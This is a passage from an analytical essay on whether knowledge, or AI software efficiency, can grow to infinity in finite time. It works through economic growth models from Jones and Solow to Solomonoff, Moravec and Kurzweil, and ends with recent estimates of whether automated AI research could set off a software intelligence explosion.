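If λ = 1, φ = 1/2 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the growth rate of knowledge settles at 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, that rate falls towards zero. Dalgaard and Kreiner thought this was gloomy, because the United Nations expected the G7 countries to have about as many people in 2050 as in 1998.

Could a growing population of researchers make knowledge infinite in Jones's model? It could not, as long as the population itself stays finite. Solving the equation gives

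A^(1−φ) = A0^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·(total research effort so far)

where effort is δ·L^λ added up over time. This total is finite at every date, so with φ below 1 knowledge is finite too.

Economists also use "increasing returns" in these models to describe the economy's total output, which can cause confusion. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, explains that because any number of people can use the same idea at once, the economy is likely to have increasing returns to scale, so doubling both the workers and the ideas more than doubles output. Those returns are compatible with any value of φ. Under a constant research effort, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time only if there are increasing returns to knowledge in producing more knowledge, which is a much stronger assumption.

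### Solow's objection

Solow, whose own 1950s growth model left technological progress unexplained, objected in 1994 to newer models that assumed constant returns to capital. By then "capital" could mean anything people accumulate, including skills and knowledge. Growth economists already knew that growth dies out in these models if returns are slightly below constant. Solow pointed out that if returns are slightly above constant, output becomes infinite in finite time.

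He holds the labour force fixed, lets output be Y = K^(1+h), where K is capital, and has people invest a fraction s of output. Capital then follows dK/dt = s·K^(1+h), the power law with φ = 1 + h. It becomes infinite after

t* = (K/Y) / (s·h)

where K/Y is the starting ratio of capital to annual output. Solow sets h at 0.05, which means that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output. He doubts that anyone could detect such a small departure from constant returns. With a tenth of output invested and K/Y equal to 1, a country like Germany or France "will achieve infinite output in about 200 years".

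The 200-year figure depends on Solow's round numbers, which make capital grow by 10% a year at the start. Slower growth would delay the explosion, but Solow argued that putting it a million years away would require an h of about 0.00001 with his other numbers, which nobody could distinguish from zero. The models therefore needed returns to be exactly constant, and he thought one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

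In a footnote, he adds that output becomes infinite only if infinite capital can produce infinite output. Otherwise the economy reaches its maximum output at a finite date.

Solow says nobody should take the calculation literally. He assumes infinite output is absurd, and uses the absurdity to show how fragile the constant-returns models are. His argument is a good reason to distrust a model that needs φ to be exactly 1. It is a weaker reason to think φ cannot be above 1 for a century or two, because the model reaches infinity only if the same exponent holds however large knowledge becomes.

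### Running the equation backwards

If we reject values of φ above 1 because of the future they imply, perhaps we can reject other values because of the past they imply. Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, start from the fact that the growth equation and today's level of knowledge determine the whole path of knowledge, past and future. Economists usually take the starting level as given by history. Hakenes and Irmen argue that this tacitly assumes a break just before the starting date, since the equation cannot explain how the economy reached that level.

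They call a path plausible if it meets two conditions:

- Knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time.
- Going back in time, knowledge approaches zero in the infinite past, but does not reach zero at any finite date.

They take the first condition from Solow. If knowledge is an essential input to production, infinite knowledge means infinite income per person.

The second needs more defence. If some fixed amount of knowledge remained however far back one went, while the population shrank towards nothing, the earliest few people would have been extremely rich. If knowledge was instead zero at a finite date, the equation with φ below 1 does not determine when it began to grow. For φ = 1/2 and g = 0.02, knowledge can stay at zero until any date t0 and then, without any cause, start to follow A = (0.01·(t − t0))².

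With a constant number of researchers, this equation is the plain power law, and only φ = 1 passes both tests. Knowledge becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above 1, and if φ is below 1, the equation implies that knowledge was zero at some date in the past. Even at φ = 0.9, knowledge that grows by 2% a year today would have been zero five centuries ago.

This result no longer holds when population growth makes research effort grow exponentially, as in Jones's model. Hakenes and Irmen find that φ = 1 then fails as well and, in their words, "knowledge was around before man". If knowledge grows by 2% a year today and research effort by 1%, the stock of knowledge in the infinite past was still 13.5% of today's.

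When φ is below 1, the model's implications for past knowledge depend on whether knowledge is now growing at exactly Jones's steady rate. Suppose φ = 1/2 and research effort grows by 1% a year, so that the steady rate is 2%. If knowledge is growing by 2.5% a year today, the model implies that it was zero 161 years ago. If it is growing by 1.5%, knowledge approaches about 6% of today's level in the infinite past, even though research effort approaches zero. Knowledge approaches zero in the infinite past, without reaching it at any earlier date, only if today's growth rate is exactly 2%.

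| φ | Constant number of researchers | Growing number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Zero at a finite date in the past, never infinite | Plausible for one exact starting level, otherwise fails in the past |
| Exactly 1 | Plausible | Above zero even in the infinite past, never infinite |
| Above 1 | Zero only in the infinite past, infinite at a finite date | Above zero even in the infinite past, infinite at a finite date |

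Population growth also makes knowledge become infinite sooner. With φ = 2 and knowledge initially growing by 2% a year, this happens in year 50 if research effort is constant, and in about year 41 if research effort grows by 1% a year.

Hakenes and Irmen report the same threshold, φ = 1, when population responds to income, as in a model by the economist Michael Kremer. This result requires a maximum rate of population growth, which they do not state as an assumption. If population can grow as fast as rising output allows, more knowledge supports more people, who produce more knowledge, and A can become infinite even when φ is below 1.

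### Does a growth model have to hold for all time?

Sandberg rejects the argument's premise because he sees no reason why a highly simplified model of a complicated process should hold forever. A model with φ above 1 might describe knowledge well until other factors take over near the divergence date. He adds that economists seem to choose equations that avoid explosive growth. If he is right, divergent models are rare in economics more because of economists' preferences than because of how knowledge grows.

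His reply also applies to the past. Professional research is a recent institution, so an equation for modern laboratories need not describe the Stone Age, and the "break" that Hakenes and Irmen object to may have actually happened.

The test for the past also has a technical weakness. In Jones's model, growth approaches its steady rate from any starting point, so paths that are almost the same today move far apart when traced backwards. In the example above, growth of 2.01% instead of 2% puts the point of zero knowledge 530 years ago. Nobody can measure the growth of knowledge to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the test cannot separate a plausible path from an implausible one. What Hakenes and Irmen describe as an improbable coincidence is partly a result of the model's stability.

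But Sandberg defends φ above 1 by conceding that the equation fails before t*, so anyone who relies on his reply cannot also take the model's prediction of infinite knowledge literally.

### Constant returns only in the limit

Neither side of this exchange answers Solow's objection to φ = 1, which he thought required impossible luck. Dalgaard and Kreiner try to answer it by replacing constant returns at every level of knowledge with a weaker condition. They argue that steady growth with a fixed population requires only that the growth rate of A approach some positive constant as A becomes very large. Before that, returns to knowledge can be increasing, decreasing, or alternating between the two.

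Their example uses a standard production function in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily existing knowledge can stand in for researchers. For σ = 2 it becomes

dA/dt = (√(b·A) + √(c·L))²

where b and c are constants. Let b and c·L both be 0.02. Knowledge grows by 8% a year when A is 1 and by 2.42% when A is 100, and the rate never falls below 2%. For σ = 1/2 the formula is

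dA/dt = 1 / (1/(b·A) + 1/(c·L))

and growth falls from 1% at A = 1 to 0.02% at A = 100. Researchers are now the bottleneck, and however much they know, they never add more than 0.02 a year. Any σ above 1 gives lasting growth with a fixed population, and any σ below 1 does not. Dalgaard and Kreiner doubt that anyone will ever be able to measure which is true.

This improves on the knife-edge, since a whole range of values for σ works. But the formula assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling A and L together exactly doubles the output of ideas. Economists usually justify such an assumption by replication, since a second identical factory with identical workers doubles production. Dalgaard and Kreiner accept that this argument does not work for scientific knowledge, where a second laboratory repeating the same experiments discovers nothing new. If we raise the right-hand side of the σ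 = 2 formula to the power 1.05, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. They exclude explosive growth at the outset, so their paper gives no independent reason to think that knowledge cannot diverge.

Martin Weitzman's 1998 model includes a mechanism that could cap the growth rate. In it, people make new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If people could explore every pair at a fixed rate, φ would be about 2 and knowledge would become infinite in finite time. In Weitzman's model they cannot keep up, and growth may settle at a constant rate that depends on how much they can process. That rate might change if AI systems did the research.

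### What the measured returns to research imply

Long-run growth data give little support to a φ above 1. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that US output per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. At such rates, it rose about tenfold over the whole period. If knowledge rose in proportion and φ were 1.2, the growth rate should have climbed from 1.75% to about 2.8%, even with no additional researchers. Instead, growth after 1970 was 1.74%.

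And there were many more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate in a field divided by the effective number of researchers. It is constant in Romer's model, but they found it falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping up the doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

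According to a 2017 version of the paper, quoted on the blog True Economics (2017), research productivity in the US economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5% a year. The number of researchers had grown to 23 times its 1930 level, according to the forum essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*. Together these figures imply that the growth rate fell by a little under half.

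The fall in research productivity gives a rough estimate of φ if researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), because research productivity is then proportional to A^(φ−1). Chip density that doubles every two years doubles 21 times in 42 years, and an 18-fold fall in research productivity over that period gives a φ of about 0.8. For the whole economy, if knowledge, as measured by productivity, rose fourfold while research productivity fell 41-fold, φ is about −1.7.

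These values are far apart, and "harder to find" means something different in each case. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. In absolute terms, each chip researcher now adds over 100,000 times as much density a year as one did in the early 1970s. Earlier work has helped enormously, but not quite enough to keep up percentage growth per researcher. In the whole-economy estimate, each researcher adds only about a tenth as much as before in absolute terms, so fishing out dominates.

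The estimates of φ would be higher if researchers duplicated one another's work. If λ is 1/2, φ for the whole economy is about −0.5. Even if the additional researchers contributed nothing, φ would be about 0.6, which is below 1 because growth slowed while knowledge rose. For chips, where the pace of doubling held steady, φ reaches 1 only if the additional researchers contributed nothing.

Allowing for a falling g would also raise these estimates of φ. The forum essay compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating faster, and argues that ideas getting harder to find is only one possible explanation. If research has become less effective for another reason, such as worse institutions, part of the decline comes from a fall in g, and φ could be higher than estimated. A single series of growth rates cannot separate the effects of g and φ.

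Researchers may also be spread across more products. Dalgaard and Kreiner point to later models that keep φ = 1 and avoid Jones's scale effect. In some of these models, the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, so no single product gets more researchers than before. This could account for much of the national figure, but it explains Moore's law poorly, because the additional researchers there all worked on the same product.

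With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows under all these estimates. At φ = 0.8, chip density now doubles every two years, but after ten more doublings the next would take about eight years. At φ = −1.7, knowledge that starts out growing by 2% a year would take about a century to double once and more than six centuries to double again. For knowledge to become infinite under such returns, research effort would have to rise with knowledge, and fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

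## What happens when computers produce the knowledge?

Doubling knowledge doesn't double the number of human researchers, but it may double the computing power that a fixed budget buys. If computers can do research, research effort then rises with knowledge, perhaps fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, published equations for this feedback in 1985, and Moravec and Kurzweil later wrote their own. Solomonoff's equations and most of Moravec's diverge in finite time, but Kurzweil argued for equations that stay finite.

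### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) considers a machine that solves problems in fields such as computer science about as well as a person does. Training the first one would cost a great deal, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. People could then buy artificial computer scientists for little more than the price of the hardware.

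Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at time zero. Solomonoff's equations are

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

R is the rate of spending on AI. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. A is the rate at which that community improves computers without help. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 a year.

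To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A·c·x and multiply both sides by R. Since R·x is dc/dt, the right-hand side becomes A·c·dc/dt, which is the rate of change of A·c²/2. So R·x and A·c²/2 always rise by the same amount. They start at R and A/2, which gives

dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c, this is close to the power law with φ = 2, and it meets the blow-up condition for any R above zero. If R is zero, c stays at 1 and computers keep improving at the old pace.

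Solomonoff put the divergence at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. The small differences may come from solving the equations numerically in time steps. Spending has a weak effect on the date, since reducing R from 1 to 0.001 delays the divergence only to year 34.

The divergence depends on the second equation as well as the first. Kendiukhov summarises the model as having computing power per dollar grow exponentially. In that case, with R = 0.1, the community would be only 4.3 times its original size in year 11.

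To estimate dates for the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equivalent to the computer science community, would then have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars after forty years. Time zero would then be 2025, and spending ten million dollars a year (R = 0.1) would put the "infinity point" at about 2036. This assumes that somebody has written human-level software by 2025, which he thought might take much longer.

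He did not expect anything to become infinite, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years instead. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the divergence date in a recent model of AI systems that automate AI research also marks the point where the model fails.

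Solomonoff's cautious forecast of a hundredfold increase depends on the equations holding almost until the divergence. With R = 0.1, the community doubles by year 5.3 and reaches ten times its original size by year 9.8. It reaches a hundred times that size only six weeks before the divergence, when computing power per dollar is about 8,700 times its starting value and doubles every 15 days. Solomonoff recognised that the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that further technologies of this kind would be discovered.

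Toby Ord of Oxford University objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital. Solomonoff's second equation does assume that a community of fixed size can keep up the same percentage growth forever, which is φ = 1 for computers. At the previous section's rough estimate for chips, φ = 0.8, c still diverges because the number of machine researchers rises fast enough to compensate. With R = 0.1, the date of divergence moves from year 11 to between years 14 and 15. Capital and construction time are harder to dismiss because the equations leave out factories, and a chip plant that takes years to build can't support a new generation of chips every fortnight.

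In a postscript, Solomonoff said that he might have underestimated the price of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of three to ten. At the rate of progress he assumed, a tenfold error would delay time zero by 13 years. But he also thought he had overestimated the amount of hardware needed by at least as much. Human scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, whereas all parts of one large machine could share everything, so a machine ten times as large should do much more than ten times as much research.

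In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter calls the basic argument "Solomonoff's law" and considers it the most compelling case for a singularity. Ord gives a simpler version in which the researchers are programs that run faster on faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Solomonoff's model is slower at first because people must buy the machines and human researchers still do much of the work.

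### Moravec's world knowledge

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, leaves money out. He relates "world knowledge", W, to the speed of computers, V, and chooses units in which every constant is 1. He first assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed:

V = exp(W)

The idea is that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If a better sorting method halves the work and a better circuit design doubles the number of circuits in the same space, a computer with both can sort four times as much in the same time.

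If people do all the research at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and W = t. Speed is e^t, which is Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a pace proportional to their speed, then

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Dividing by exp(W) and integrating shows that exp(−W) falls at a constant rate. W becomes infinite when exp(−W) reaches zero. Moravec counts time from that date, so t is negative until then, and the solution is

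W = log(−1/t), with V = −1/t

Speed follows a hyperbola, and knowledge is its logarithm.

He thought the most realistic case was that people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, which gives dW/dt = 1 + V. Knowledge then grows steadily at first, as it would under people alone, and still becomes infinite at t = 0, but almost all of the increase comes in the final second. Suppose that people working alone double the speed of computers every two years. Computers then match the human contribution to research two years before the divergence. From then until one second before the divergence, computers become about 90 million times faster, but W rises only as much as people alone would have raised it in 53 years.

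Moravec decided that V = exp(W) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of it takes longer to search. He tried functions that grow more slowly, including V = exp(√W), and still got a singularity. When he set V = W, he got ordinary exponential growth instead.

He also tried V = W², on the assumption that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing,

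dW/dt = W² + 1

Dividing by W² + 1 and integrating gives arctan W = t if W starts at zero, so

W = tan t

Knowledge becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57, by which time people alone would have raised W only to 1.57.

Moravec could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W². He guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be "non-computably rapid". A function is non-computable if no program can calculate its values, and some such functions outgrow every computable function.

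His own 2003 note shows that the guess was wrong. If computers do all the research, W starts at 1 and V = W^((n+1)/n), then

W = (n/(n − t))^n

This becomes infinite at t = n. With n = 10, W is 1,024 at t = 5, compared with 148 for the exponential e^t.

On the finite side of the boundary, V = W·(1 + log W) gives the double exponential exp(e^t − 1), and another logarithmic factor gives a triple exponential. A short program can calculate either to any accuracy. Moravec wondered whether multiplying infinitely many of these factors together would give a function on the edge of a singularity. The product gives no such function, because the factors approach 1 so slowly that it is infinite for every W above 1.

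### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, starts with the case that Moravec found to be exponential. The speed of computation is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Together these give W = W0·exp(c1·c2·t). Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that they grow exponentially whatever happens to knowledge:

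N = c3·exp(c4·t)

dW/dt = c2·N·V

The solution is a double exponential, finite at every date:

W = W0·exp((c1·c2·c3/c4)·exp(c4·t))

As evidence, he says computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around 1950, and every year by the time he wrote. On the curve he fitted to the data, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains around 2049. Even then, computing power per dollar would still take eight months to double.

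These three doubling times fit a divergent curve at least as well as a double exponential. For the power law with φ above 1, the doubling time implied by the current growth rate falls linearly and reaches zero at the divergence date. A fall from three years in 1900 to two in 1950 and one in 2000 would put the divergence in 2050, with a φ of about 1.03. Three rounded numbers are far too few to establish that date.

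Kurzweil knew that stronger feedback would diverge, and noted in the appendix that even "the modest" dW/dt = W² produces a singularity. He rejected such equations partly because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy seem to be finite. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Ord quotes, he said it was hard to explain how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

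Physical limits on information are a good reason not to take a divergence literally, but they don't favour a double exponential over a hyperbola. They might stop either one, because every curve that grows without limit eventually exceeds any finite ceiling. If the ceiling is 10^80 times the starting level, then in Moravec's units the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) passes it just before t = 1, the double exponential exp(e^t − 1) at about t = 5.2, and a plain exponential at about t = 184.

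Kurzweil's other argument in the exchange, as Sandberg quotes it, concerns the value of knowledge. He found it difficult to justify a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to a power above 1, but could justify one equal to knowledge multiplied by its logarithm. His example was the Internet. If the number of users doubles, the Internet serves twice as many people and becomes somewhat more valuable to each, though not twice as valuable. He took the value to each of n users to be proportional to log n, which makes the total value proportional to n log n. Metcalfe's law makes it proportional to n² instead.

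In the appendix, this becomes

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

When W starts at 1, the solution is Moravec's double exponential exp(e^t − 1). (Kurzweil prints exp(e^t), which solves the equation without the first W.)

But his premise allows other conclusions. If the value to each user rises as n^0.1, doubling the number of users makes the Internet only 7% more valuable to each one, which also fits his intuition. The total value is then n^1.1, and an equation with that exponent diverges. He also assumes, without establishing it, that the value of a network measures how fast its users produce new knowledge.

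Grace Solomonoff's biography of her late husband, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), describes his Infinity Point as an early version of the Singularity that Kurzweil made popular. Both ideas involve a feedback loop between computers and research, but Kurzweil rejected the infinity.

### Feedback from knowledge to resources

Sandberg questions why Kurzweil's resources, N, should grow independently of knowledge, W. A more knowledgeable society would presumably be richer and spend more on computers. He argues that any positive feedback from W to N would restore the finite-time singularity. Kurzweil describes such a feedback in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for his book's fifteenth anniversary, where he writes that as computation becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to advancing it.

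Sandberg's claim that any feedback makes knowledge diverge in finite time holds if N rises as a positive power of W. For example, if N is proportional to W^0.1, then W grows at a rate proportional to W^1.1 and diverges. But the claim fails if N rises only in proportion to 1 + log W, because knowledge then follows the double exponential and does not diverge in finite time.

Kurzweil's own solution can even be rewritten in this form. Since ln(W/W0) and N both grow in proportion to exp(c4·t), his equation is equivalent to

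dW/dt = c4·W·ln(W/W0)

His curve would therefore look the same if resources grew with the logarithm of knowledge instead of growing by themselves. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time if each doubling of knowledge raises resources by a fixed percentage, however small, but not if each doubling raises them by a fixed amount.

This conclusion depends on another of his assumptions, that knowledge grows exponentially when resources are constant. If φ is 0.8 under constant resources, resources must rise by more than 15% with each doubling of knowledge for W to diverge.

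Kurzweil's history of computing suggests that resources also have much less effect than his equation implies. In the equation, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to resources, N. By his figures, the doubling time fell from two years to one between 1950 and 2000, so the growth rate only doubled, and N should have doubled too. But the computer industry grew far more than twofold in that time. Either most of the industry's money bought computers without speeding up their improvement, or improvements became much harder to find.

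## Does automated AI research meet the condition for divergence?

Solomonoff's feedback loop depended on the price of hardware, so each round needed new chips and eventually new factories. Most newer models hold hardware fixed. Better software lets the same computers do more research, which improves the software further. Whether this loop diverges depends mainly on two parameters, and nobody has measured either well.

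### The software feedback loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power available to run them, the amount of research labour is

L = C·A

Ord, in his Forethought study, puts this into Jones's equation for knowledge, with 1 − β as the exponent on A:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant, this is the power law with φ = 1 + λ − β. Efficiency becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β.

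As before, λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The new parameter, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that a fixed research staff can achieve by 29%. A positive β fits the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

With AI researchers, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 because it adds researchers, and by 0.71 because the problems get harder. The product is 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and φ is 1.1.

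In this model, A is the number of researchers the computers can run and does not measure how clever they are. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Two quantities called r

Papers use r in two ways. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so confusing them changes the calculated time of divergence but not whether the model diverges.

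If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.2 and φ is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is the same but φ is 1.05, and divergence takes twice as long from the same initial growth rate. Mistaking the ratio for φ would make the predicted time to divergence half the correct value in the first case and a quarter of it in the second.

The ratio λ/β is popular because people can estimate it before AI does any research. In Jones's model, when the number of human researchers grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. The ratio is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The ratio alone does not give a date for divergence, because calculating one also requires the value of λ or β.

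### How hard it is to see the difference

Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If that rate stayed constant, efficiency would reach 2.72 after one year.

| φ | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Divergence date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 35 | 1,024 | year 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 20 | 148 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 14 | 58 | never |

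After a year, each level is only about 5% above the next. Measurements of software efficiency are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of recent efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on which improvements researchers count and how large the models are.

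Three years would be enough to separate the curves only if staff and computing power stayed constant throughout. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If software progress sped up during such growth, the new chips might be the cause, and φ could still be below 1.

The bottom row also shows that progress can be very rapid even when the condition for divergence is not met. At φ = 0.9, software becomes 58 times as efficient in five years.

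### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most detailed estimate of the ratio. They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays constant. Research effort depends on labour and on computing power for experiments, and a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by α%. Their r is therefore λα/β, which is smaller than Eth and Davidson's ratio whenever α is below 1.

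They start from a study of computer vision by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They then adjust this figure five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after the main training run, for instance through fine-tuning | 4 |
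| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The value in the second row alone determines the outcome. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers. They chose two as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If doubling efficiency were worth only one doubling of researchers, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

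They are very uncertain about r, so they spread its probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of that probability lies above 1, which they round to a 60% chance of acceleration. The 60% figure reflects their judgement about how wrong the median could be.

Davidson and Houlden do not expect a divergence, because they assume that software efficiency has an upper limit. Each time efficiency doubles, r falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 once software is about 50 times as efficient as at the start.

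They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, and that the switch to AI researchers would immediately make progress about eight times faster, which reduces the doubling time to 11 days. With their median values of 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, the feedback then shortens the doubling time by only a little over a tenth before r falls below 1. Without the limit on software, the same values would lead to a divergence in about eleven months.

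Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that the software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At the median, the initial jump in speed contributes much more to these results than r being above 1. The size of that jump is uncertain. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by anywhere from twofold to twentyfold. Davidson and Houlden's equation implies that software progress would become about 15 times faster. The 30 copies multiply its speed by only 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work, while thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a speedup of eight instead, to be cautious.

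### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and his co-authors look for "self-sustaining acceleration" in research that current AI systems still share with people. The term means that the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency rises, while staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. This is the condition φ > 1 at today's level of efficiency. It is weaker than the blow-up condition, since φ can be above 1 now and fall below it later.

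In this analysis, more efficient software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort makes software more efficient. Each step in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a 1% change in the input. Multiplying the elasticities, and allowing for ideas getting harder to find, gives the strength of the loop, which must exceed 1 for divergence.

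The calculation goes as follows:

- Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return to research, λ/β, of 1.
- Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many different benchmarks on one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal rise in software efficiency has the same effect.
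- For the loop to reach a strength of 1, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

The last of these effects is the hardest to measure. The AI company Anthropic surveyed its engineers for the April 2026 system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a gain of 16 index points from early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, to Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56. It would have reached 1 if engineers had become about twelve times as productive.

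Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but call their calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Even if it were right, making engineers four times as productive would not make research four times as fast, because research also depends on other inputs. But the 9% is an average, and they think each new point now adds more than earlier ones did.

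Their conclusion is more sensitive to the growth of software efficiency than one would expect from the 9% and 15%. They use a 2024 estimate, covering only the main training stage, that efficiency triples each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for all software improvements. The table gives the strength of the loop under both estimates, assuming that research inputs triple every year.

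| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With the most optimistic figures, the loop already exceeds 1. This is probably not true, because it assumes that the engineers' own estimate is accurate and that the gain applies to all research. But the data available to outsiders do not rule it out.

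A second method from Cunningham and colleagues suggests the opposite. It multiplies the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number that compares the value of better AI researchers with that of more of them. They put this number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI for the loop to reach 1, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

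According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop can be strong even if people still play a large part in the research, provided they evaluate AI-generated contributions and use them efficiently. The model also includes the generation time, Ord's term for the delay before an improvement raises research productivity.

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 is for a future company in which AI does all the cognitive work. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 is an average over a period that began when AI contributed almost nothing, so the two figures don't really conflict.

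### What the laboratories report

The laboratories have published other signs of acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues list several of them. All are self-reported.

Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision in half of the cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

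An engineer who writes eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures a research input, and the 100-fold increase could have started from almost nothing. If research inputs are growing that much faster but software is not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen, which weakens the feedback loop.

Outside the laboratories, the reported gains are smaller. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such self-assessments may be unreliable, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

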